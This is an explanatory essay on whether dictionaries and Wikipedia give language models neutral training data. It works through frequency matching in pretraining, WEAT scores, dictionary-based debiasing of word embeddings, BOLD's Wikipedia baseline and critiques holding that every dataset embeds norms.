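# Do dictionaries and Wikipedia give language models unbiased training data?

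## How text-prediction systems learn from dictionaries, encyclopedias and the web

A language model is a computer program that predicts missing or following words from the words around them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Developers train a model on a body of text called a training corpus, which for large models holds trillions of words. Most of this text comes from web pages, and a small part comes from reference works (dictionaries and encyclopedias). Developers use Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit, more than any other reference work.

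Because reference works have a reputation for neutrality, some developers and researchers treat them as safe training text, as a corrective for worse text, or as a baseline for measuring a model's bias. Whether that reputation holds up depends partly on what a model learns from its training text, which is largely how often word patterns occur.

### Prediction as frequency matching

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) defines pretraining, the long first stage of training, as training a model to predict the next token in a corpus. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the token the writer actually used would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to label the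 text, because it already contains the correct next token.

Masked-word prediction is a variant that blanks out a word in the middle of a sentence, as in "The ___ took the patient's temperature", and lets the model use the words on both sides to predict it. Google's BERT, released in 2018, made this method popular, and developers still use it. The Turkish model in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) trains on next-word prediction for the first 16.6 percent of its main training run, then switches to masked words.

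Both methods reward a model for the same thing, as this invented example shows. Suppose a corpus contains each opening below exactly 100 times, followed by the words shown.

| Opening | "she" | "he" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that … | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| The engineer said that … | 18 | 74 | 8 |
| The neighbour said that … | 46 | 47 | 7 |

Training scores each prediction with a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. A confident right guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong guess costs a great deal. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "she" after "The nurse said that". If we count only "she" against everything else, the average penalty over the 100 sentences is

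−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The penalty is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.64 at p = 0.95. It is lowest, at 0.50, when p = 0.8, the only value for which 0.8/p equals 0.2/(1 − p). So the best prediction is the frequency in the corpus. A model that gave "she" and "he" equal chances here, for the sake of fairness, would score worse in training.

Real models do not store a table like this one. Most long openings occur only once in any corpus, so a model has to apply what it learned from similar contexts, and its probabilities only approximate the counts. The context includes all the preceding text, so style can also affect the prediction. A model may give "she" a different probability after three paragraphs of encyclopedic prose than after three paragraphs of a romance novel.

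The figure of 80 in 100 is a proportion of sentences. It could arise because most nurses are women, because novelists like to write nurses as women, or because of which hospitals reporters visited, and the penalty for a wrong prediction is the same in every case.

Chatbots then go through further training, which can move their probabilities away from those of the corpus. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes Japanese models whose training ends with such a stage, in which they learn from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers. Frequency matching describes a model after pretraining but before this further training.

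### Word embeddings and the WEAT score

Much of the early research on bias in language technology studied word embeddings, a simpler product of the same counting. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) explain in *Are We Consistently Biased?* that if "man" appears more often near "programmer" or "engineer", and "woman" more often near "homemaker" or "nurse", embeddings built from the text will reproduce that social pattern. They illustrate this with a well-known analogy that Bolukbasi and colleagues drew from an embedding in 2016: man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker.

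The crudest embedding is a row of co-occurrence counts. In this invented example, each word has two numbers, which count how often it appears within a few words of "salary" and of "family".

| Word | Near "salary" | Near "family" |
|---|---|---|
| man | 40 | 30 |
| woman | 30 | 40 |
| programmer | 20 | 0 |
| engineer | 24 | 10 |
| nurse | 10 | 24 |
| homemaker | 0 | 20 |

Practical methods compress information about each word's neighbours into perhaps a few hundred numbers, but the same principle applies. "Man" and "programmer" come out as similar because they appear near the same words, even if they never appear in the same sentence.

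The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both lists (a list's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers). For "man" and "programmer" that is (40 × 20 + 30 × 0) / (50 × 20) = 0.80. For "woman" and "programmer" it is 0.60. Because of the division, only the proportions within each list affect the result, so a common word has no advantage over a rare one.

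Caliskan and colleagues turned this into a test in 2017, the Word Embedding Association Test or WEAT. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people respond to words. As Lauscher and Glavaš set it out, WEAT needs four lists of words. Two are targets, X and Y, for example mathematical words and artistic words. Two are attributes, A and B, for example male words and female words. Each target word w gets an association score:

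s(w) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size then compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

In this example, X contains "programmer" and "engineer", Y contains "nurse" and "homemaker", A contains only "man", and B only "woman". The counts above give these scores.

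| Target word | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer (X) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| engineer (X) | 0.97 | 0.86 | +0.11 |
| nurse (Y) | 0.86 | 0.97 | −0.11 |
| homemaker (Y) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The mean of s is +0.155 for X and −0.155 for Y, a difference of 0.31. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.16, gives a d of about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2 for target lists of equal size. WEAT measures departure from zero, the value at which both lists of occupations have the same average association with "man" relative to "woman".

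A large d from four words proves little, though. WEAT includes a permutation test, which shuffles the target words into new pairs of lists and counts how often a random split gives a bigger gap than the real one. Four words can form two lists of two in only six ways. The split above has the largest gap of the six, but a split picked at random would have the largest gap one time in six. The lists used in practice are longer. On real text, Lauscher and Glavaš found that the scores depend on both the corpus and the method that builds the embedding.

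### How much reference text goes into training

Language models of BERT's generation learned largely from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied most of the words in BERT's training data, and the rest came from BookCorpus, a collection of books by unpublished authors.

Corpora have since grown far faster than encyclopedias. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) assembled Dolma, an open English corpus of 3,059 billion tokens, for research. Wikipedia and its sister project for textbooks, Wikibooks, account for 4.3 billion of those tokens, or about 0.14 percent, while web pages account for 2,479 billion.

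Developers often repeat the text they think best, so a source's raw share of a corpus does not fully show how much a model trains on it. In *The Pile* (2020), Gao, Biderman and colleagues called Wikipedia "a standard source of high-quality text" and showed it to a model three times in each pass over the whole corpus. Later practice varies widely. The table below adds the Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues built entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text, and the Japanese LLM-jp-4. It also includes the corpora for the open English model in *Olmo 3* (2025), a Brazilian model in *Manacá-1B* (2026) and some small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026).

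| Source | Reference text in the mix | Share of the mix | Passes over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | English Wikipedia | 1.53% (of bytes) | 3 |
| Soldaini and colleagues | Wikipedia, Wikibooks | 0.14% | 1, as collected |
| Kandpal and colleagues | eight Wikimedia wikis | 8.6% | 6 |
| *Olmo 3* | Wikipedia, Wikibooks | 0.04% | no repeats |
| *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | Wikipedia | 6.0% | no repeats |
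| *Manacá-1B* | Portuguese Wikipedia | 3.1% | about 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Wikipedia in four languages, Wikibooks | about 0.4% | about 2 in the first phase |

The Common Pile share includes Wiktionary, Wikiquote, Wikinews and other sites as well as Wikipedia, along with the talk pages where editors argue about changes. It is also high because openly licensed text is scarce. Wikipedia makes up a large share of the Brazilian corpus and the small research corpus because they total only about 20 billion and 60 billion tokens, respectively.

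The LLM-jp-4 figures are calculated from the sizes and weights that Liu and colleagues list. They gave Wikipedia a sampling weight of 8, compared with 4 for the English web pages that scored highest for educational value, 1 for those with middle scores and 0 for those with the lowest. The weights are relative, so 8 does not mean eight passes through Wikipedia. They raise the share of encyclopedic text from about 0.06 percent to about 0.4 percent.

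Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that repeating good text can work better than adding poor text, even when fresh text is plentiful, and they tested this on their own sources. They trained a small model on each of the larger sources alone, scored each model on standard tests of knowledge and common sense, and gave more weight to the sources whose models did well. They assumed the small sources were good. For a final stretch of training, they raised the share of Wikimedia text to 15.3 percent.

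Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 13 mixtures of text and tested it on Japanese tasks such as question answering. Both teams wanted capable models. The heavy weight they gave encyclopedias is some evidence that such text helps a model answer questions, but it gives no indication of whether the text is neutral.

Suppose that "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" 80 times in 100 on web pages and 50 times in 100 in an encyclopedia. If the encyclopedia supplies 0.14 percent of all such sentences, the pooled frequency is 0.7996, which is practically the same as 0.8. At 8.6 percent, it is 0.774. Even an encyclopedia with perfectly balanced pronouns would therefore barely shift a web-scale model through its share of tokens alone, unless the prompt resembled an encyclopedia and the model continued it in that style.

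Token shares don't capture all of Wikipedia's influence. The corpus in *OPEN-1B* (2026) has no separate Wikipedia portion, only web crawls, code, and mathematical and scientific text, but web crawls can contain encyclopedia pages and copies of them. Some developers also rank other web pages by their similarity to Wikipedia.

There is now also a good deal of training text generated from encyclopedias. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) trained the model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* on Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic material and on the German part of a synthetic collection generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. The whole collection has more than 41 billion words, or roughly 700,000 for every original article, and may amplify whatever those articles emphasise or leave out.

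Dictionaries contribute much less running text. Wiktionary is one of eight wikis in the Common Pile, and none of the other corpora in the table lists a dictionary as a source. Dictionaries have had a more distinct role in word embeddings. Dict2Vec, a method in Lauscher and Glavaš's comparison, learns from ordinary text and also from glosses, the sentences in which a dictionary defines each sense of a word. If two words appear in each other's definitions, Dict2Vec treats them as strongly related. A lexicographer's choices can therefore directly affect how close the embedding places two words, even if the dictionary adds little text.

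### Three things called bias

Bias means a systematic departure from some standard. In the debate over training text, the word refers to three different kinds of departure, and a corpus can have little of one kind and a lot of another.

A statistical skew is a difference between the frequencies in a text or model and the frequencies someone takes as the standard. A probability of 0.8 for "she" after "The nurse said that" is skewed toward women if the standard is an even split, but toward men if the standard is a workforce in which 90% of nurses are women. A skew can be harmless. For example, one of the ten original WEAT tests measures whether a word embedding places flowers closer than insects to pleasant words, and few people would want to correct an embedding that does.

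A text contains a stereotype when it ascribes a trait to a whole group, and a slur when it demeans the group's members. Both violate a moral standard for how to speak about people, and a single sentence can violate it regardless of what is frequent in the rest of the corpus. Developers often delete abusive language. Soldaini and colleagues trained one automatic classifier to recognise hateful language and another to recognise sexual and similar content, ran both over their web text, and removed every sentence that scored above a threshold. Such filters catch insults much more readily than polite stereotypes, and they are also less effective at preventing a model from making every nurse a woman.

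Unequal performance is a system's failure to work about as well for one group of users as for another. It can occur even if the model never produces an offensive word. Droste and colleagues, for instance, complain that general multilingual models underrepresent German, and they raised its share in their own corpus to compensate.

Filtering abusive language out of training data can make a model's performance less equal across groups. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge research showing that existing methods for detecting toxic language discriminate against minority groups. If a filter deletes harmless sentences in a group's dialect, the model has less of that dialect to learn from.

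"Wikipedia is less biased than the web" combines at least three claims, about offensive language, about who gets covered, and about which kinds of writing are included. An encyclopedia could contain no slurs but still cover men far more often than women and give a model almost no examples of how people type to their friends.

Some people treat dictionaries and Wikipedia as neutral, arguing that careful editing and broad sourcing make them fair enough to train models on and to compare other text against. Critics answer that every dataset reflects standards of what is normal, correct or worth recording, usually those of the majority or of the people who wrote the text.

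## The case for reference works as a neutral baseline

People who treat reference works as neutral usually point to how they are made. Professional lexicographers edit dictionaries. Volunteers revise Wikipedia in public, under rules that require reliable sources, and any reader can challenge a sentence that looks slanted. Both kinds of text contain very little abuse, and their writers aim to describe things, while much of the web is written to sell or persuade. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, chose the sources of a medical training corpus on similar grounds, adopting a definition of high-quality data as text that people wrote and that went through editorial review.

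There is a stronger argument for dictionaries. A language model learns how often word patterns occur, but a lexicographer has to write a definition of "nurse" that fits every nurse. The definition should therefore leave out anything true only of most nurses, such as being a woman. If lexicographers do this consistently, a definition gives a word's meaning without the associations it has picked up in use.

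Developers and researchers have relied on this reputation in different ways. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) report in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that the developers of GPT-3 and PaLM filtered web pages with classifiers that scored their similarity to Wikipedia, books and other trusted text. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tests whether language models can tell biased edits from neutral rewrites, using the decisions of Wikipedia's editors as the correct answers. Neutrality matters even more when researchers correct word embeddings with dictionary definitions or use Wikipedia text as the baseline for measuring a model's bias.

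### Correcting word embeddings with a dictionary

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, call dictionaries an "impartial, objective and unbiased source of word meaning". They wanted to avoid a limitation of earlier debiasing methods, which require someone to know in advance which bias to look for and to write a word list for it. The method that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016, for example, uses pairs like "she" and "he" to define a gender direction among the embeddings, then removes the part of each supposedly neutral word's embedding that lies in that direction. Kaneko and Bollegala argue that a dictionary makes such lists unnecessary because its definitions indicate what information each embedding should keep.

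Their method starts with a finished embedding w for each word and a vector s(w) for the word's gloss. The gloss vector is a weighted average of the embeddings of the words in the gloss, with rare words weighted more heavily, minus a component that the gloss vectors share. A small neural network, the encoder E, turns w into a corrected embedding E(w). Training adjusts the encoder to minimize the sum of three penalties.

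The preservation penalty is for losing information. A second small network, the decoder D₁, tries to rebuild the original embedding from the corrected one, and the penalty is the squared distance by which it misses:

‖w − D₁(E(w))‖²

The agreement penalty works the same way, except that another decoder, D₂, tries to rebuild the gloss vector:

‖s(w) − D₂(E(w))‖²

The orthogonality penalty is the one aimed directly at bias. It splits w into a part that points in the direction of the gloss and a leftover part, φ, at right angles to it. The leftover is everything in the embedding that the gloss doesn't account for. The penalty is the square of a product that equals zero when the encoded leftover and the corrected word are at right angles:

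(E(φ) · E(w))²

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have only two numbers, one for medicine and one for femaleness, and that "nurse" is (4, 3). A gloss such as "a person trained to care for the sick" might have the vector (1, 0). The part of "nurse" in that direction is (4, 0), so the leftover is (0, 3), which is all gender. The easiest way for the encoder to lower the penalty is to shrink the gender number. Now suppose that the gloss contains the word "woman" and has the vector (0.8, 0.6), which points in the same direction as (4, 3). The leftover and the penalty are both zero, and the association with women stays, so the method removes a stereotype only if the lexicographer left it out of the gloss.

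Kaneko and Bollegala took their glosses from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. They corrected three widely used sets of embeddings: Word2Vec, trained on news; GloVe, trained on web pages; and fastText, trained on Wikipedia, other web text and news. In each set, about 54,500 to 64,800 words had a usable gloss. Because the encoder works on the embeddings themselves, it can also correct words that no dictionary includes yet.

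The table gives WEAT effect sizes before and after the correction, for five of the eight word sets they used.

| WEAT word sets | Word2Vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers / insects | 1.46 → 1.35 | 1.48 → 1.54 | 1.29 → 1.09 |
| European / African American names | 0.46 → 0.16 | 1.33 → 1.04 | 0.79 → 0.46 |
| maths / arts | 0.85 → 0.53 | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.14 → 0.86 |
| science / arts | 1.18 → 0.96 | 1.21 → 1.44 | 1.16 → 0.88 |
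| physical / mental conditions | 0.90 → 0.57 | 1.03 → 0.98 | 0.83 → 0.63 |

Across all eight word sets and three embeddings, 20 of the 24 scores moved closer to zero, most of them modestly. With GloVe, the two scores for associating men with mathematics and science moved further from zero, and the mathematics score nearly doubled. The published table marks most of its largest effects as statistically insignificant, which looks like a labelling mistake, so the effect sizes are more reliable than the significance labels.

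That may be specific to one set of embeddings. On another version of GloVe, the same two scores fell, from 0.49 to 0.35 and from 1.22 to 1.05. But on that version Bolukbasi and colleagues' word-list method brought the science score to −0.11, so the dictionary reduced this bias much less. Kaneko and Bollegala correctly reply that only their method lowered all five scores they compared, including those unrelated to gender, but two of the five measure harmless skews (flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons).

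The correction also had only a small effect on a practical task. The researchers used sentences about occupations to test a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. With GloVe, the program did 19.9 points better when the answer fitted the stereotype than when it didn't, and the correction reduced this gap to 17.4 points. With fastText, the gap stayed at 18.1. However, the corrected embeddings often matched human judgements of word similarity better than the originals, probably because the glosses added information about meaning.

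Kaneko and Bollegala noticed that several occupations remained close to the female direction after the correction, and they suspected that the dictionary definitions were the cause. WordNet defines "homemaker" as "a wife who manages a household while her husband earns the family income", and one of its definitions of "nurse" is "a woman who is the custodian of children". Kaneko and Bollegala describe such cases as rare, but warn users to watch for them and suggest combining several dictionaries.

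The "nurse" gloss also describes a different job, that of a nursemaid. Most embeddings have only one vector per spelling, so the method pools all of a word's glosses, and a definition of nursemaids influences the vector for hospital nurses.

### How neutral the glosses are

The best evidence for defenders of dictionaries comes from An, Liu and Zhang (2022), who checked definitions directly in *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions*. In Oxford's online dictionary, they looked up 40 occupations that people tend to associate with one gender, and 39 of the definitions contained none of the 1,441 gendered words on their list. They also looked up 379 words that do refer to one gender, such as "countrywoman" and "fraternal", and 327 of those definitions contained a gendered word. So these definitions mostly mention gender when it is part of the meaning and omit it when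 it is only a stereotype, as the argument for dictionaries predicts.

The count covers only 40 occupations and only explicit words like "woman" and "he". It also comes from a different dictionary than the example of the homemaker and her husband, so some dictionaries may be close to neutral and others less so.

An and colleagues also found that the earlier method can turn neutral definitions into biased vectors. Kaneko and Bollegala built each gloss vector from existing word embeddings, which are biased. If "care" already lies close to "woman", a gloss for "nurse" that mentions care will get a female-leaning vector even if it contains no gendered words. In plain GloVe, An and colleagues found a strong correlation between how gendered an occupation's embedding was and how gendered its gloss vector was.

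Their own method, DD-GloVe, therefore trains embeddings starting from random numbers, which carry no associations. Penalties during training pull each word toward its gloss, discourage whatever the gloss leaves out, and push the word to be only as gendered as its gloss. The method also reweights the corpus slightly. If a word has become more female than its gloss, its appearances near male words count a little more and those near female words a little less.

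The table compares plain GloVe with both dictionary methods and with Double-Hard Debias, which uses a word list. A lower figure means less bias. The gap in the fourth row comes from the same kind of pronoun test as before. The last row shows how well a clustering program sorted strongly gendered words into male and female groups, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Measure | Plain GloVe | Dictionary, applied afterwards | DD-GloVe | Word list |
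|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, gender and career/family | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| WEAT, gender and maths/arts | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| WEAT, race and pleasantness | 1.18 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| Pronoun gap (points) | 11.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Sorting by gender (accuracy) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.607 | 0.563 |

The older method again raised the score for mathematics and the arts, so the first rise looks less like chance. It also left the gendered words as easy to sort as before. DD-GloVe did far better on both measures, although the word list still did better on pronouns.

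An and colleagues switched their penalties on and off to find out how much of this is due to the dictionary. Pulling words toward their glosses had almost no effect by itself, with career/family scores between 1.74 and 1.78. Most of the improvement came from the penalty that compares a word with its gloss along a gender direction, and without it the score was 1.76. To define this direction, An and colleagues supplied "she" and "he", and the program searched the dictionary for words with similar definitions, such as "heroine", "witch" and "headmaster". A person still has to name the bias to be removed, though a single pair of words is enough.

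The choice of word pair matters too. Starting from "woman" and "man" left the score at 1.69, compared with 1.25 for "she" and "he". An and colleagues blame definitions that are too general, such as "a human being of either sex; a person" for "man".

The researchers trained their embeddings on Wikipedia and, in effect, used another reference work to remove associations that the embeddings would otherwise have learned from it.

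Dictionary methods have since proved modestly useful alongside others. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings*, found that the dictionary method lowered the mean gender score on WEAT across four sets of embeddings from 1.22 to 0.97, while two methods based on a gender direction lowered it to 0.93 and 0.91. Only the dictionary method clearly improved the match with human judgements of word similarity. Combining all three methods reduced bias more than using one alone. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) raises the possibility that definitions could replace word lists, which are tedious to make and hard to extend to many languages.

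All these results are about embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. Today's language models compute a new representation of a word for each sentence it appears in, and An and colleagues left open whether definitions would help those models.

### Measuring models against Wikipedia text

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used Wikipedia differently in *BOLD*, comparing model-written text with human text from Wikipedia. The Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset (BOLD) consists of 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia, in five domains.

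| Domain | Groups | Openings |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | 18 | 10,195 |
| Gender | 2 | 3,204 |
| Race | 4 | 7,657 |
| Religious and spiritual beliefs | 7 | 639 |
| Political ideology | 12 | 1,984 |

Dhamala and colleagues wanted sentence openings for models to continue that resemble natural writing, since hand-made ones can provoke the very bias the tester had in mind. They chose Wikipedia because it covers many subjects and demographic groups, has authors from diverse backgrounds and has a procedure for quality control. They took sentences that mention a person or group near the start and kept the first six to nine words, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". A model continues each opening, and automatic measures score the model's text and the original Wikipedia sentence in the same way. One continuation of the flight nurse opening called the nurse "she", so it counted as female.

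The measures cover sentiment, toxicity, emotional tone, gender and "regard", which is how favourably a text presents the person or group in it. Crowd workers agreed with the main gender measure about 91 percent of the time, and with the sentiment and toxicity measures about 80 percent of the time. The models tested were BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and CTRL, a model that can write in a chosen style. They date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores are out of date, but people still use the dataset.

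Dhamala and colleagues concluded that most of the models showed more social bias than Wikipedia. What such a comparison can detect depends on a simple identity. If a standard of fairness exists, the model's distance from it has two parts:

model − standard = (model − Wikipedia) + (Wikipedia − standard)

Comparing a model with Wikipedia measures only the difference between the two. The result leaves out any skew Wikipedia has relative to the standard, so a model with the same skew has an excess bias of zero.

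The published counts for two groups of professions show how large the missing part can be. The table below gives the male share of texts that the main gender measure labelled male or female. The standard is an even split because it is easy to compute, although one could also argue for using the real share of men in each profession.

| Texts | Male : female | Male share | Distance from even split | Distance from Wikipedia |
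|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | | | | |
| Wikipedia | 66 : 10 | 86.8% | +36.8 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 146 : 19 | 88.5% | +38.5 | +1.6 |
| BERT | 58 : 20 | 74.4% | +24.4 | −12.5 |
| Healthcare and medicine | | | | |
| Wikipedia | 11 : 31 | 26.2% | −23.8 | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 43 : 68 | 38.7% | −11.3 | +12.5 |
| BERT | 24 : 58 | 29.3% | −20.7 | +3.1 |

In science and technology, GPT-2 wrote almost eight male texts for every female one. That is 38.5 points from an even split but only 1.6 points from Wikipedia, which has nearly the same skew. BERT wrote about three male texts for every female one, yet measured against Wikipedia it counts as biased toward women.

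GPT-2's healthcare texts were closer to an even split between men and women than Wikipedia's, but measured against Wikipedia, they count as a shift of 12.5 points toward men. A developer who trained GPT-2 to match Wikipedia would make it write about fewer men in healthcare. Only 42 of the 1,173 Wikipedia texts in this group had a gender label, however, so chance could explain a gap of this size.

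The result also depends on how one measures the skew. In science and technology, GPT-2's ratio of male to female texts was close to Wikipedia's, but GPT-2 mentioned gender about twice as often. Its surplus of male texts was therefore clearly larger as a share of all 4,153 texts, at 3.1 percent compared with 1.3 percent for Wikipedia.

Dhamala and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's authors are demographically unrepresentative, note that its biases resemble those of the models, and caution users against treating its sentences as "a fair baseline". They also published the raw counts, so anyone can redo the comparison with another standard.

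Some researchers have used Wikipedia as a baseline anyway. Maslenkova and colleagues trained nine small models and reported how far the sentiment of each model's text shifted from Wikipedia's. Their sentiment classifier rated 12.6 percent of the Wikipedia texts about Hispanic and Latino Americans as negative, the highest figure for any ethnic group, compared with 4.4 percent for texts about men and 2.9 percent for texts about women. Most of the models wrote less negatively about Hispanic and Latino Americans than Wikipedia did, and the researchers reasonably describe this as a correction. But if Wikipedia were neutral, a shift away from it would be a bias, so they need a different standard to call the shift a correction.

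The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that BOLD may inherit biases from its source. Several newer studies keep BOLD's openings but replace its Wikipedia baseline. *MASCRDM* (2026) takes a sentiment score of zero for every group as the ideal. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares each group with a reference group. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gives models different personas and subtracts each model's default score, so the default behaviour has a gap of zero by construction. This method therefore misses any bias in the default, just as a comparison with Wikipedia misses any bias in Wikipedia.

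### Less biased than the alternatives

Defenders of reference works can best answer these objections by giving up the word "unbiased". They can admit the homemaker gloss and the lopsided coverage of scientists, and claim only that the text that would replace reference works is worse. An and colleagues already come close to this position when they call their gloss vectors "relatively neutral". This weaker claim is enough for a developer choosing between an encyclopedia and a web forum as training text, but not for someone who wants to subtract Wikipedia's score from a model's, because that requires Wikipedia's own bias to be close to zero, or at least known.

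The comparative claim can also be tested once the alternative and the kind of bias are specified. BOLD offers a rough test. The table compares Wikipedia's sentences with the models' continuations, including CTRL's in the styles of Wikipedia and two Reddit forums. The male-to-female ratio is averaged over the four groups of professions. The other columns give the share of texts that presented a person unfavourably.

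| Text | Male : female ratio | Negative, African American | Negative, European American | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.29 | 13.8% | 12.5% | 1.3 |
| BERT | 1.25 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 | 3.18 | 30.6% | 30.3% | 0.3 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 2.94 | 25.0% | 25.1% | −0.1 |
| CTRL, opinion forum | 1.85 | 34.1% | 33.2% | 0.9 |
| CTRL, "thoughts" forum | 2.15 | 32.0% | 31.8% | 0.2 |

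Wikipedia is much less hostile than the forum-style text, which supports the defenders. But it is more skewed toward men, with a higher ratio than either forum style. The difference between the two racial groups was also larger in Wikipedia's own sentences than in any model's output, although all the differences are small. The forum-style text was written by models imitating forums, so a proper test would score what people actually wrote there.

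Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the corpus at a time and, in some runs, removing whole sources. Books and web pages contributed most to toxic output. They were also the most useful sources for answering questions, so a developer who avoided them in favour of cleaner text would get a less capable model.

Wikipedia now has a direct competitor in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had four language models rate the political slant of articles from both. All four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, and on average they rated Wikipedia articles neutral 9.24 percentage points more often. Claude showed the largest difference, rating 34.7 percent of Wikipedia's articles neutral and 15.2 percent of Grokipedia's. The models may favour Wikipedia's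 style because they were trained on so much of it. Even so, Claude found some slant in about two thirds of the Wikipedia articles.

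## The argument that every dataset embeds norms

Many critics of training data would expect some slant in any encyclopedia, however carefully its editors work. They argue that anyone who assembles a body of text must decide what belongs in it, and that these decisions favour some people's standards over others'. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, writes that training datasets "can never be neutral".

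Critics rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but one can reconstruct it in four steps:

1. A corpus is finite, so it contains only a selection of the text that people have written or could have written.
2. Whoever selects text, or names and sorts the things it describes, needs criteria for doing so.
3. Those criteria express judgements about what is worth recording and what counts as normal.
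4. A system trained to predict the corpus reproduces those judgements as defaults, which it falls back on when nothing in the prompt points elsewhere.

If all four steps hold, a model trained on dictionaries and Wikipedia takes on somebody's norms, just as a model trained on forum posts does, though the norms will differ. This would be true even if nobody had bad intentions and the corpus contained no offensive sentences.

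### Selecting text and naming things

It is hard to dispute that a corpus is a selection. Even a developer who gathered every surviving document would have only what literate people had a reason to write down. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) retell a story about Cyc, a hand-entered database of common knowledge. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had on record from that time was. This error could arise even if every entry was accurate. Encyclopedias have the same gap by design, since their editors include people for being notable.

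Even a developer who draws web pages at random needs criteria. Someone has to decide which sources to draw from, in which languages, and whether a page of advertising counts as text. Cleaning the data requires criteria too. Ciston points out that anyone who removes outliers from a dataset first has to decide what is normal.

Labeling also requires choices, even when every label is accurate. Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews* (2022), an illustrated essay by Dylan Baker, includes a photograph of Seattle with objects boxed and given labels such as "building" and "tree". In a second version, the labels include "structure, nonreligious" and "plant, non medicinal". These labels are just as accurate, and they look odd only to readers who don't usually classify things by religion and medicine.

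Baker's other example is a program that judges whether shapes are shaded. Suppose it gets 10 of 40 shapes wrong. The errors might include 5 of the 20 round shapes and 5 of the 20 pointed ones, so the program looks fair. But the same errors might include 9 of the 20 small shapes and only 1 of the 20 large ones. A researcher who didn't think to record size would report no bias. BOLD, the test built from Wikipedia sentences, has the same limit, since its scores don't measure how a model writes about groups missing from its list.

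In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) made the general case that categories embed norms. They studied classification systems ranging from lists of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, and concluded that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". One of their examples is the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of mental disorders, which presented a moral judgement as a medical one by classing homosexuality as an illness, until gay and lesbian advocates lobbied for its removal.

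The idea that people can make such judgements without noticing owes much to Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988). Writing about science, Haraway criticised the ideal of an observer who sees everything from nowhere in particular, which she called the "god trick". She argued that every observer has a body, a place in society and particular instruments, which affect what the observer can see. Members of a dominant group can easily forget this about themselves because their category is unmarked, meaning that it needs no label; her examples are "Man" and "White". She kept objectivity as a goal, and argued that people get closer to it by admitting where they are looking from, so that others can hold them to account.

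*Disembodied Machine Learning* (Waseem, Lulz and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to language data. One of its cases is the Penn Treebank tagset, the standard list of word classes that programs use to label English words as nouns, verbs and so on. The tagset comes from a linguistic theory that its makers developed by observing particular kinds of English, so it fits those kinds better than slang or other varieties, even though it looks like plain grammar. Waseem and colleagues conclude that the search for bias-free models is redundant, and that methods for removing bias correct only a fraction of it.

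### From criteria to judgements

The third step, that criteria express judgements about worth and normality, has good support where people label data by hand. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) surveys research on how datasets are made. Researchers who built pornography detectors, for instance, mostly looked for features of thin, nude, female-looking bodies, so they had built a narrow idea of pornography into the task before anyone labelled an image. In another case, an audit of image collections found that annotators had labelled people as men even when the figure was too small to tell their gender.

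Labels also depend on rules that few users of a dataset see. One team followed the documented procedure for building ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and got a measurably different collection. Much of the difference came from how many annotators had to agree before a label counted. Paullada and colleagues therefore object to the common term "ground truth" for such labels.

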